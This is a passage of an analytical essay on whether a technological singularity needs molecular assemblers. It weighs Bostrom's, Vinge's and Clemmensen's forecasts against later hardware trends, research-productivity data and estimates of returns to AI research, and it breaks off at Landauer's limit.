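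The long delay is some evidence against the early optimists, but less than it seems, because few people have tried to build an assembler. The US government launched a multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, and Drexler recalls in the later edition of his book that researchers in many older fields relabelled their work as nanotechnology. Most of the money went to new materials, coatings and electronics, and Drexler began calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish it. He blamed the lack of progress on the belief that his machines were impossible. Neither Smalley's arguments nor Jones's established that they were. But no experiment has demonstrated the error rates, speeds or range of reactions that the replication calculation requires, so nobody can yet predict when the first assembler will be built.

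## Whether a singularity could happen without assemblers

Nobody can date a singularity that needs an assembler until someone can predict when engineers will build the first one. Several writers in the 1990s thought a singularity could happen without an assembler. Bostrom addressed this most directly, in the 1998 comment on Vinge that Brin, Broderick and colleagues later reprinted. He thought the two most important technologies were superintelligence and mature molecular nanotechnology, by which he meant a nearly general assembler. He left open which would come first.

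### Bostrom's cases

| | With superintelligence | Without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **With assemblers** | a singularity, in which even the Earth might become a giant computer within days | very fast progress, but no singularity |
| **Without assemblers** | perhaps a singularity, without the most radical physical changes | not discussed |

Bostrom believed either technology would fairly soon lead to the other. Assemblers would make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. Programmers could then let the software develop through learning methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, which he guessed might take as little as a few years, or they could copy outstanding human brains into computers and run them fast. If the learning methods failed and nobody could copy a brain, the singularity would be delayed.

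Chip makers have since supplied the hardware without assemblers, which tests part of this reasoning. In 2018 the fastest computers passed Bostrom's highest estimate of the brain's computing power, and neural networks improved very quickly in the following years, much as he had expected. But by October 2026 nobody had shown a system that outperforms the best people in practically every field, which is his definition of superintelligence. The delay doesn't refute him, because *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) allowed up to ten years between the first sufficiently powerful supercomputer and the time when AI researchers would have such machines to experiment with.

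The step from superintelligence to assemblers is less certain. A superintelligence could presumably search through designs and plan experiments far better than people can. But it could not make a chemically impossible reaction happen, and no one has shown that all the reactions a general assembler needs are possible. The best evidence in Bostrom's favour comes from protein design, where neural networks now propose new proteins that chemists can make and test. This helps with the first stage of Drexler's 1981 plan but is still far from the last.

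Bostrom expected that with assemblers alone, designing complex machines and medical instruments would remain a huge problem, and that it would presumably take several years before nanotechnology made most things. Vinge agreed that this would not be a singularity and gave the stronger reason that tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

Several years is still extremely fast. American factories took about forty years to change from steam engines to electric motors. If assemblers replaced most of the world's manufacturing in a tenth of that time, anyone who defines the singularity by speed could reasonably say that one had happened. Bostrom's verdict therefore depends on defining the singularity by more than speed.

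His judgement that design would stay hard is sounder, partly because software that thinks would also have to be hard to write in this case. By his own reasoning, people would have assemblers without superintelligence for long only if learning methods failed and nobody could copy a brain. Software that designs complicated machines would probably be poor then too.

He wrote only that with superintelligence alone "there might still be a singularity". Without assemblers, nobody would turn the Earth into a computer in a few days, but important features of the world could still change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include experience and intelligent processing. "Might" is too cautious under Vinge's definition, which equates the singularity with the arrival of a superhuman mind. If the singularity is judged by the speed of change, the answer depends largely on which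 changes count. A superintelligence could change mathematics, software and finance at the speed of its hardware, but houses and power stations only as fast as people or machines could build them.

Software can also multiply without assemblers. Drexler proposed assemblers because ordinary machines cannot copy themselves, but anyone can copy a program within minutes to any computer large enough to run it. Bostrom pointed out that once one AI has mastered a field, others can match it immediately by loading its program or its network's connection strengths instead of repeating the training. Sandberg concluded in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2013) that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if minds can be copied in this way. But every copy needs a computer to run on, so once the existing computers are full, growth depends on how fast factories can make more.

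### The other routes

Unlike Vinge, Clemmensen counted assemblers among the routes to a singularity, along with genetic engineering, neural implants and AI, and wrote that any one of these could set it off. He thought assemblers would do so mainly by multiplying computing power, and that the new computers would not need nanotechnological parts. In the scenario he thought most likely, assemblers arrive last, after a superhuman entity has rewritten its software and gained control of machine tools.

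Artificial intelligence needs powerful computers, but neither Vinge nor Yudkowsky assumed that assemblers would have to make them. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. In November 1996 Yudkowsky based a forecast on ordinary computers in a letter to an admirer of nanotechnology whom *Fortune* had interviewed. He estimated that a brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that computers at the time performed 10^12. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years at eighteen months each, and he allowed three more years for the runaway. He concluded that the scenes in *The Diamond Age*, a novel set in a world where nanotechnology is part of daily life, were unlikely because superhuman minds would arrive before people had time to get used to nanotechnology.

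In 1996, Clemmensen thought AI research was almost entirely academic and had major gaps to fill, though he mentioned neural networks among the newer approaches that might work. Neural networks have since become the basis of nearly all advanced AI, and the companies that build them use chips made in ordinary factories.

Vinge's second route, a network that wakes up together with its users, needs only computers and cables. He thought the internet might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". As evidence of its power, he suggested that the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without the help administrators could get on Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. The internet connected about a million computers then, and some six billion people use it today. The network has not woken up, which is fairly strong evidence that size and connections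 are not enough. Clemmensen never thought they were, and in July 1998 he described the network as raw material that a programmer with a linked set of development tools would deliberately turn into something superhuman.

He preferred teams of people and computers because they required no breakthrough in understanding minds or brains. The person would set goals, recognize patterns and make decisions. The computer would store, search and calculate, and would present its results as moving pictures that the person could take in as fast as the scenery in a flight simulator. In 1996 he thought the person would need only a joystick and a microphone to reply. By May 1998 Clemmensen had decided that an ordinary mouse and monitor would do, that one person was enough, and that the computers of the day might already be powerful enough. On this view only the software was missing, so the route did not depend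 on assemblers.

Vinge had proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and organizers later did. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with their own computers. But as chess programs improved, their human partners had less to add. A team beats a program working alone only while the person has knowledge the program lacks. If invention follows the same pattern, human-computer teams will be a stage on the way to AI, and counting them as a separate route to a singularity overstates the number of routes.

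Neural implants seem to depend more on nanotechnology. Vinge thought an implant carrying even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that surgeons might not have to choose the target neurons precisely, because brains adapt. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but it would need "an enormous web of electrodes" in exactly the right places. Adding a connection of that capacity without giving up an existing one would be harder still. Vinge suggested experiments with animal embryos, in which the brain would grow around the electrodes.

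The implants that let paralysed patients produce 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023 carried roughly 50 bits a second, at eight bits to a letter. That is half of Vinge's modest figure and about one twenty-thousandth of his ambitious one. Each patient had some 250 electrodes, and making and implanting them does not require molecular machines. Connecting to each of the optic nerve's million or so fibres might well require something like Drexler's devices. Even then, Clemmensen saw no proof that the brain has untapped powers that a better connection would release.

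Biological enhancement depends least on better computers. Clemmensen could not see how genetic engineering would quickly produce people of much greater ability, though he thought engineers might use it to build a "wet computer" out of living tissue. Geneticists can now edit genes without assemblers by using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place with an enzyme found in bacteria. Raising intelligence this way is difficult because very many genes affect it, each of them slightly. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing among a couple's embryos by their genes would gain only about 2.5 IQ points. A child also needs at least twenty years to become a researcher, so each cycle of enhancement would take a generation.

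Brain emulation means mapping a particular brain in detail and running the result as a program. Bostrom linked it to assemblers. In his 1998 comment he wrote that people with nanotechnology could presumably do it, and in a 2005 postscript he wrote that mature molecular nanotechnology could make it possible. Once such a copy existed, programmers might improve its design.

Researchers can also map a brain by preserving it, cutting it into extremely thin slices and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of a fruit fly's brain with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The same year, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so at that rate it would fill 1.7 billion terabytes. More machines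 and money could handle that much data. A harder problem is that the images may not contain enough information, because they show where the connections are but don't fully show how each one behaves. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, and they still cannot reproduce all of its behaviour from the map. Instruments that could examine a brain molecule by molecule would help, so emulation has the strongest hidden dependence on nanotechnology of all these routes.

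### Whether many routes make a singularity more likely

Vinge called the variety of routes "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". The reasoning is sound if the routes can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four routes, each with a 30 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7^4, or 24 percent, so there is a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

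Now suppose that all four routes need the same thing to happen first, and that it has a 50 percent chance of happening. If it happens, each route has a 60 percent chance of succeeding. If it doesn't, none can succeed. Each route still has a 30 percent chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4), or 49 percent.

| Number of routes | At least one succeeds, if independent | At least one succeeds, if all share the precondition |
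|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 2 | 51 percent | 42 percent |
| 4 | 76 percent | 49 percent |
| 8 | 94 percent | 50 percent |

With a shared precondition, further routes soon stop helping, because the total can never exceed 50 percent.

Vinge's list falls between these two extremes. He wrote that his first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and he exempted only biology. If three of the illustrative routes share the precondition and the fourth is independent, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. Even that figure is on the high side, because the three routes overlap in other ways. A network and its users are already a kind of human-computer team, and an implant is a closer connection within such a team.

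Learning whether a precondition holds also changes the total. If the hardware has certainly arrived, the same made-up figures give 96 percent. However, nobody has good grounds for the 60 percent in that calculation, and the routes may share another precondition that has not been met. Still, the possibility that computers might stop improving is a much weaker reason to doubt Vinge's forecast now than it was in 1993.

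### How computers improved without assemblers

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, based his singularity scenario on exponential growth in hardware. The essential point for him was that this growth should last at least until people have created their successors. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described hardware improvement as a curve that lies on top of the curves of individual technologies, much as Kurzweil had.

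Bostrom made the same point in 1998 and tried to predict which technologies would come next. He thought the existing kind of silicon chip would reach its physical limit in about 2007. Chip makers could then print finer circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, use larger wafers, stack circuits in layers and connect many moderately fast processors. He put molecular nanotechnology and quantum computing in the longer term. That summer, Clemmensen likewise told the Extropians that he could see the next twenty years of steps, and that none of them needed a fundamental breakthrough.

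Both were largely right. Chip makers print a circuit by projecting its pattern onto coated silicon, and light of a shorter wavelength allows finer lines. For years they printed finer lines with 193-nanometre light than most engineers had thought possible. In 2019 they started selling chips printed with extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, which their machines produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. This method is still what Drexler called bulk technology. Makers of AI hardware also stack eight or more memory chips, much as a company Bostrom admired in 1998 was learning to do.

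Intel's 1997 Pentium II processor had 7.5 million transistors. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor has 208 billion, on two joined pieces of silicon. That is nearly 28,000 times as many, or a doubling about every 22 months for 27 years.

Whole computers improved faster than individual chips, because their builders also used more chips. Bostrom gave the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 as 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached 1.7 × 10^18 in November 2024, an average doubling time of 16 months. Clemmensen had expected a millionfold increase in twenty years, assuming a doubling every year. Bostrom's figure for Moore's law, a doubling every eighteen months, would give an increase of about 10,000 times over the same period. The fastest supercomputer of June 2018 was about 90,000 times as fast as that of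 June 1998.

Higher spending accounts for only a small part of the growth in computer speed. In 1998 the US government ordered a computer for Livermore that would perform 10^13 operations a second and cost 85 million dollars. El Capitan is about 170,000 times as fast and cost about 600 million dollars, or seven times as much before adjusting for inflation.

Bostrom's dates for brain-sized hardware therefore held up well. His lower estimate for a brain was 10^14 operations a second, based on Moravec's comparison with robot vision, and he expected supercomputers to reach it between 2004 and 2008. They reached it in 2005. His upper estimate of 10^17 came from counting the signals that pass between neurons, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed between 2015 and 2024. They reached it in 2018. These dates depend on his estimates of the brain, and nobody knows whether those are right.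 In 2005 he wrote that a very detailed simulation of every neuron might need 2 × 10^19 operations a second, which is more than ten times El Capitan's speed.

AI companies build larger clusters than government laboratories do. Amazon reported in October 2025 that a cluster it built for the AI company Anthropic contained nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own AI chips. Chips of that kind each perform about 7 × 10^14 operations a second at the low precision that neural networks use, so together they could reach about 3 × 10^20. That is about 3,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate for a human brain.

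This much capacity matters because a network has to learn before it can do anything. A brain that performs 10^17 operations a second performs about 10^26 in thirty years. If an artificial network needs that many to learn what an adult knows, a computer exactly as powerful as a brain would take thirty years to train it. A cluster a thousand times as powerful would take less than two weeks. These times are rough, since networks learn less efficiently than people in many respects and no cluster runs at full speed all the time, but the difference between them is why Vinge was right to ask for hardware much more powerful than a brain.

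In his 1998 comment, Sandberg considered what would happen if nanotechnology turned out to be harder than expected. He imagined that Moore's law would reach the scale of nanotechnology by about 2020 but that molecular parts would not be ready until 2030. Demand for computing might then weaken, or it might push the industry towards massively parallel systems. By 2030 the industry might have moved so far in that direction that it no longer wanted the molecular parts. The industry has since moved to parallel systems. Processor clock speeds have risen only slowly since about 2005, so it is now easier to use twice the hardware to run twice as many AIs than to make one AI think twice as fast.

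Assemblers would still be valuable. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts. Drexler's proposed computers would perform 10^16 on one watt, or about 7,000 times as many operations for the same electricity. A cluster that now needs its own power station could run on the electricity a few dozen houses use. Superintelligence would be much cheaper to run and easier to multiply, but people can build the computers without assemblers as long as they are willing to pay for the power.

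Hardware alone does not produce a mind. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commenters, remarked that if people could model a small insect's intelligence, a million times more memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects". He thought better software would have to come from slow human designers or from automatic evolution. Neural networks turned out to be a kind of automatic evolution in his sense, because nobody writes their abilities by hand and they improve with more computing power and data. His objection still applies to any ability that does not improve in this way.

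### If neither technology arrives

Vinge (2007) described a world with neither superintelligence nor assemblers, which Bostrom did not discuss. Vinge's talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, was for an audience interested in very long-term planning. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, but he thought a good science-fiction writer should consider the alternatives. Vinge (2010) repeated his dates of 2005 to 2030 for the singularity.

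In Vinge's scenario, the failure begins with software. Engineers start larger and larger projects to use their more powerful computers, and the projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers see no reason to buy faster computers that no one can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though chips have not reached a physical limit. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly because scientists have no new generation of computers to help them. Strong AI never arrives, and neither do other advances, including general assemblers, that would have needed something like it to succeed fully. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering their retirement homes, asking where the singularity was.

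In this chain of events, assemblers depend on AI. Many Extropians had expected the reverse, with assemblers supplying the computers on which AI would run. Vinge's version fits later events better, because computers did not need assemblers, while AI has already helped a lot in designing molecular machines. The last step in his chain is the weakest, because chemists might build a simple assembler by patient experiment, without strong AI. Vinge claimed only that assemblers would need AI to reach their full potential.

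The software failure that was supposed to start this chain of events has not happened. Many large software projects still fail, but neural networks gave people a use for almost unlimited computing power, so demand for the fastest chips rose instead of falling. The chain could still start later if AI stopped improving despite heavy spending on enormous clusters. Companies would then cut their orders, and chip makers would have less money to develop the next generation.

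Vinge did not expect a world without a singularity to be peaceful. He sketched three such futures: a golden age in which a smaller population enjoys a high standard of living, a return to nuclear confrontation between great powers, and a cycle in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age, and urged people to settle other parts of the solar system so that one disaster could not end the human species.

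His scenario also affects the odds of Bostrom's cases, because the more one technology helps with the other, the less likely people are to end up with only one of them. Suppose, again only for illustration, that superintelligence and assemblers each have a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, each of the four cases has a 25 percent chance. If assemblers instead have an 80 percent chance with superintelligence and a 20 percent chance without it, their overall chance is still 50 percent. But the chances of getting both technologies and of getting neither each rise to 40 percent, and each case with only one falls to 10 percent.

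For now, the world is closest to one of the mixed cases. AI has advanced a long way but there are no assemblers, so any singularity in the near future would have to begin with ordinary computers and factories.

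## The objection that improvements get harder to find

A singularity that begins with ordinary computers needs someone, human or machine, to keep finding ways to improve them. Robin Hanson doubted that there were enough large improvements to find. In September 1996 he compared the problem to improving the world economy. He wrote that people understand the basics of the economy and can improve it, yet nobody expects an explosion, because good changes are hard to find and each one usually helps only a little. Hanson allowed that Clemmensen's "big wins" might exist if human minds are badly designed, but he suspected that minds are better designed than Clemmensen thought.

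Clemmensen rejected the analogy because people understand computers far better than they understand the economy. He also didn't think his argument depended on minds being badly designed. When programmers replace a system that evolved piecemeal, they can use its behaviour as the specification for a new one, which generally runs better. Nobody could yet do this with the brain, but a mind that included a computer could start by improving the computer, which people already understood. As evidence that the gains would continue, he cited the thirty-year record of computing, in which Moore's law had not slowed down even though somebody argued every year that it had to.

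That record shows that engineers kept finding improvements, but not that the improvements stayed equally easy to find, which Hanson had questioned.

In Vinge's scenario without a singularity, hardware levels off early in the 2000s because nobody can automate its design. People have very powerful hardware, but no machine ever wakes up. This scenario makes sense only if each improvement is harder than the last, since otherwise the same engineers could have continued at the same pace indefinitely. Vinge therefore shared Hanson's premise for human designers. He expected a singularity because he thought machines would take over the design work before people ran out of manageable improvements.

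Hardware kept improving in the early 2000s. Design software had taken over much of the routine work of laying out circuits, but people still directed it.

### What it took to keep Moore's law going

The industry kept its pace by hiring more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it takes to keep a technology growing at a steady percentage rate. They divide the technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it and call the result research productivity. To estimate the number of researchers, they divide research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, a fixed number of researchers would produce a fixed growth rate, and research productivity would stay constant.

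The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35 percent a year for nearly half a century, but by 2014 maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in this field therefore fell by about 6.8 percent a year.

The working-paper version by Bloom and colleagues (2017) gives similar results for other fields. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for medical work on cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85 percent of the firms in their sample, by an average of about 10 percent a year.

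Bloom and colleagues found that, across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. They looked at the whole economy because productivity could fall in every field and still hold steady overall if inventors kept opening new fields. The one exception to the decline was the 1990s, when productivity rose slightly. The measure of effort is crude because it includes spending on books, music and films, but no plausible correction would remove a difference that large. The science and technology blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, which found the same decline in China and Germany.

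These results undo Clemmensen's argument from the record. Chip development involved 18 times as much work in 2014 as in 1971. The longer growth equation gives a rough idea of what would have happened if the industry had kept its staff at the 1971 level. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1), the industry's record implies that φ is about 0.8. With a fixed staff, the number of transistors on a chip would then have grown about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three million-fold. Each doubling would by that time have taken eight years instead of two.

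Whether this means that ideas got "harder" to find depends on the unit of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* post on the paper found it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had doubled in density about 25 times, to some 32 million times the original. The post put the increase in researchers at 25 times and asked why anyone should be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than going from one to two. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", since a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did. But Clemmensen had measured progress in doublings himself, so the objection doesn't support his argument.

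A shortage of ideas may not be the cause either. In his 2005 talk to programmers, Vinge credited Steve Edelson with "Edelson's law", which holds that if knowledge grows exponentially, so does the number of inventions that people could make but don't. Hanson had also thought that good ideas were plentiful and that most of the cost lay in trying them out. On this view, the shortage is of labour, which machines might supply.

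### When machines supply the researchers

A runaway requires each doubling of a technology to supply more research than the next doubling needs. This happens when the returns to research, r, are above 1, where r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, but their r was about 5 between 1971 and 2014, when transistor counts doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled about four times.

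Suppose programs did all the design work and a chip with twice the transistors could run twice as many of them. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.8, each doubling would take only 57 percent as long as the one before. If the first took two years, the infinite series of doublings would take less than five years. Yudkowsky's series, which ignored growing difficulty, took four. Including the difficulty makes so little difference because the number of programs grows much faster than the difficulty does. The calculation also assumes that factories deliver each new chip as soon as the programs have designed it, which no real factory could do.

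For the American economy as a whole, by contrast, r was only about 0.35, because productivity grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year while research effort grew by 4.3 percent. At that value, feedback from technology to the number of researchers would fade out unless something else kept adding researchers.

Software is the most important case, because a developer can put a better program to work without building a factory. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made an early attempt to measure the returns to software research by comparing improvements in fields such as computer vision and computer chess with the research that went into them. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research organization Epoch AI, puts their estimate of r at about 1.25, but treats one of the two exponents behind that ratio as uncertain by about a factor of ten, so r could easily be above or below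 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes from the same work that returns to software research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI research could keep speeding itself up through better software alone, on existing computers. Later that year Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI research from historical data, and their central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated that once AI did all the research, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half, if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way. Eth and Davidson co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent check on their argument.

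| Technology | r | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, 1971 to 2014 | about 5 | growth rates in Bloom and colleagues |
| US economy since the 1930s | about 0.35 | research effort in Bloom and colleagues, with productivity growth of about 1.5 percent a year |
| Software, including computer vision and chess | about 1.25 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Three fields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill |

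The software estimates lean towards a runaway, but they are uncertain. Chan and colleagues call the data limited and the modelling assumptions stylized. A better estimate would require data on how AI companies divide their spending between people, computing for experiments, and computing for running AI researchers, and the companies publish little of this. Computing for experiments also grew very quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra computing. If so, adding researchers without adding computing would produce less progress than these values of r suggest.

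An r above 1 does not by itself mean a fast runaway, because the speed also depends on λ. At an r of 1.5 and a λ of 1, software has to become a thousand times better, which takes ten doublings, before progress is ten times as fast. *GATE* starts from a λ of 0.4, and at its r of 1.25 each doubling takes only about 5 percent less time than the last. Progress would be ten times as fast only after about 42 doublings, or a three-trillion-fold improvement, and nobody knows whether software can still improve that much. With the same λ and an r of 0.8, each doubling would take 7 percent longer than the last.

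Better AI also has to increase research effort, and r does not measure whether it does. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply r by how much software improvements raise the abilities of AI systems and by how much those abilities raise research effort. Growth sustains itself only if the product is above 1. Their rough calculation is that it is currently below 1, partly because labour is only a fraction of the inputs to research.

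Even if r is well below 1, technology can advance rapidly if the number of researchers grows fast enough for other reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a model in which research productivity falls both as technology advances and as more researchers join. The paper assumes that AI research effort matches human effort at the start of a decade and then grows about fivefold a year, compared with a historical 4 percent. After ten years the level of technology is about 50 times higher, which would otherwise take more than 300 years. Progress would slow again once the supply of researchers stopped growing so fast, so this is not a runaway in the mathematical sense, but it would probably count as a singularity if the term is defined by speed.

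### Chalmers's assumption and Thorstad's case against it

Philosophers have argued about the same balance in terms of intelligence. Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument step by step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. The crucial step is what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, each machine could build a successor that exceeds it by at least as large a proportion as it exceeded its own designer.

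He thought this was the most promising place to attack the argument. Intelligence might have an upper limit, each gain might lead to a smaller one, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

Chalmers then argued that the thesis has to hold only for one kind of machine and for a limited number of steps. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, for example, gains of 10 percent per step reach that level in 49 steps. The argument also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. A machine could use its programming ability to improve that ability in the same way, and its other abilities would improve too, to the extent that they depend on programming. He found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

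Equal proportional gains at equal intervals produce only exponential growth. Runaway growth also requires the intervals to get shorter, as they do in Yudkowsky's doubling series. Chalmers treated this as a separate "speed explosion", so the argument for ever greater intelligence could succeed even if the one for ever greater speed failed. He allowed decades for the step from slightly superhuman machines to superintelligence.

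Chalmers had little evidence for the thesis. He suggested that a 10 percent gain in relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10 percent, and gave Alan Turing as an example. He thought Turing's design abilities differed only a little from an average person's, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two good objections to this example. First, it describes a single moment at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains will stay large through many rounds of improvement. Second, it equates intelligence with the ability to design, but many of Turing's contemporaries were probably as intelligent as he was and did not design computers. The first objection also applies to the restricted version of the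 thesis, because one example is not enough evidence for 49 steps.

Thorstad's general argument is that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish in the shallows are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the remaining discoveries would be just as hard for machines to make.

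The growing difficulty of finding improvements might matter less if each improvement led to more researchers. Thorstad uses the 18-fold rise in chip researchers as evidence against a runaway, but the same data imply an r of about 5. Declining research productivity means that a fixed number of researchers will make slower progress, but it doesn't show what happens when the number of researchers grows along with the technology. Thorstad himself notes that several models of explosive growth already include the decline. His better point is that even a slight decline adds up over many rounds of improvement, so although r has been above 1 in the data so far, it may not stay there while AI improves a thousandfold.

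Thorstad raises the same doubt about Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates a machine's rate of improvement by dividing the design effort put into it by its resistance to improvement, and expects an intelligence explosion if effort is high while resistance stays low. He expects low resistance partly because programmers could give an AI more to read, run it on better hardware or simplify a copied brain. Thorstad accepts that such steps would bring quick early gains but sees no reason to think the gains would continue.

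Thorstad also argues that abilities improve much more slowly than computers do. He relies on a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved by roughly equal steps. This resembles Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", but is supported by measurements. The result depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance, however. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one, so equal steps in Elo multiply the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that his own argument would succeed on some scales of intelligence and fail on others, such as a logarithmic one. For a runaway, a more useful scale is the amount of research a system can do, which neither Elo points nor the number of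 transistors measures.

A series of improvements might also stall for a while and then resume. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, considered this in reply to Max More, who accepted human-level AI but doubted that it would quickly lead to anything drastically superhuman. In Yudkowsky's account, a self-improving program uses each gain in intelligence to make its own code more efficient, which raises its intelligence again. The program stalls when these efficiency gains become too small. He expected the main stall to come before human level, while the program could tune its parts but could not yet understand its overall design. EURISKO, a self-modifying program of the early 1980s, had stalled in roughly this way because it could not program new fields for itself. Once a program got past this stall, Yudkowsky expected it to rapidly surpass human ability.

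Yudkowsky admitted that all people have about the same intelligence, which favoured More's view because human level might be where minds naturally stop improving. He answered that brains do not redesign themselves. Evolution stopped enlarging them when the benefit of extra neurons no longer justified the food they required, and we can infer little from that about how hard it would be to improve a program. The answer is reasonable, but it only removes a reason to expect a stall at human level. Yudkowsky had no evidence about where programs would stall, and he called his account a series of educated guesses.

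### Physical limits

Even if r stays high, physics must stop the growth eventually. Ramez Naam (1997), then at Microsoft, asked the Extropians in *Constraints on the "singularity"* to work out where the limits lie. When Clemmensen objected that nothing required the curve to flatten, Naam explained that by levelling off he meant any growth slower than hyperbolic. Clemmensen was predicting exponential growth with occasional increases in its rate, so they differed mainly over how close the limits were. Naam returned to the subject in a 2026 essay.

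Naam's first limit was size. Chip makers had progressed mostly by printing finer lines, and quantum mechanics restricts how small and precise a part can be. Clemmensen answered that this limit was many orders of magnitude away and that computers were mostly empty space. Circuits covered perhaps a tenth of the area they could, and transistors were thousands of times further apart vertically than across the chip. He was right about the empty space, since memory makers now stack more than two hundred layers of cells on one chip. But he was too confident about quantum effects. Within ten years, the insulation inside transistors was so thin that electrons leaked through it, and in 2007 Intel had to switch to a different material.

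Naam's second limit was the speed of light, which restricts both how fast a superintelligence can spread and how fast signals can cross its "brain". Even so, a computer the size of a small country could send signals from end to end as quickly as a human brain does. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a human brain, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time.

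How fast a superintelligence can spread is a tighter limit on its growth in the long run. Clemmensen thought it would run short of matter before the speed of light became a constraint, but the speed of light also limits how much matter it can reach. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of the time since it set out. After a thousand years, doubling that volume takes at least another 260 years, so growth that depends on gathering matter cannot stay exponential forever.

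Naam's third limit concerned assemblers. He thought the result of a complex assembly process would be so sensitive to tiny details that engineers could design it only by trial and error. Clemmensen replied that assemblers follow digital instructions, so the product should come out the same every time, like music from a CD. In a second message Naam distinguished machines under central control, which might avoid the problem, from swarms whose members divide the work among themselves. He thought the results would be even harder to predict if the machines also copied themselves. Clemmensen's reply holds for machines under central control, which include the factories in Drexler's *Nanosystems*. Naam was probably right about swarms, because their behaviour would depend on temperature, raw materials and how many machines were present at the start. This would make swarms hard to design, but physics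 does not forbid them.

The next day Naam added that theory can be a bottleneck. Technology advances quickly until it nears the limits of what scientists understand, then slows until somebody produces a better theory. Nuclear power fits this pattern, since nobody could have built a reactor before physicists understood fission. But steam engines were in use for more than a century before physicists explained what limits their efficiency, and neural networks improved enormously while researchers still had no good theory of why they work so well.

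Naam also wanted numbers, such as the most computing power a given volume could hold. Yudkowsky proposed that the universe's computing power might be infinite, but Naam answered that known physics offers no way to get infinite computing power. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Nobody knows how to build a computer close to that limit, and such a computer would be hotter than the centre of a star.

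Energy sets a more useful limit for ordinary computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k·T·ln 2

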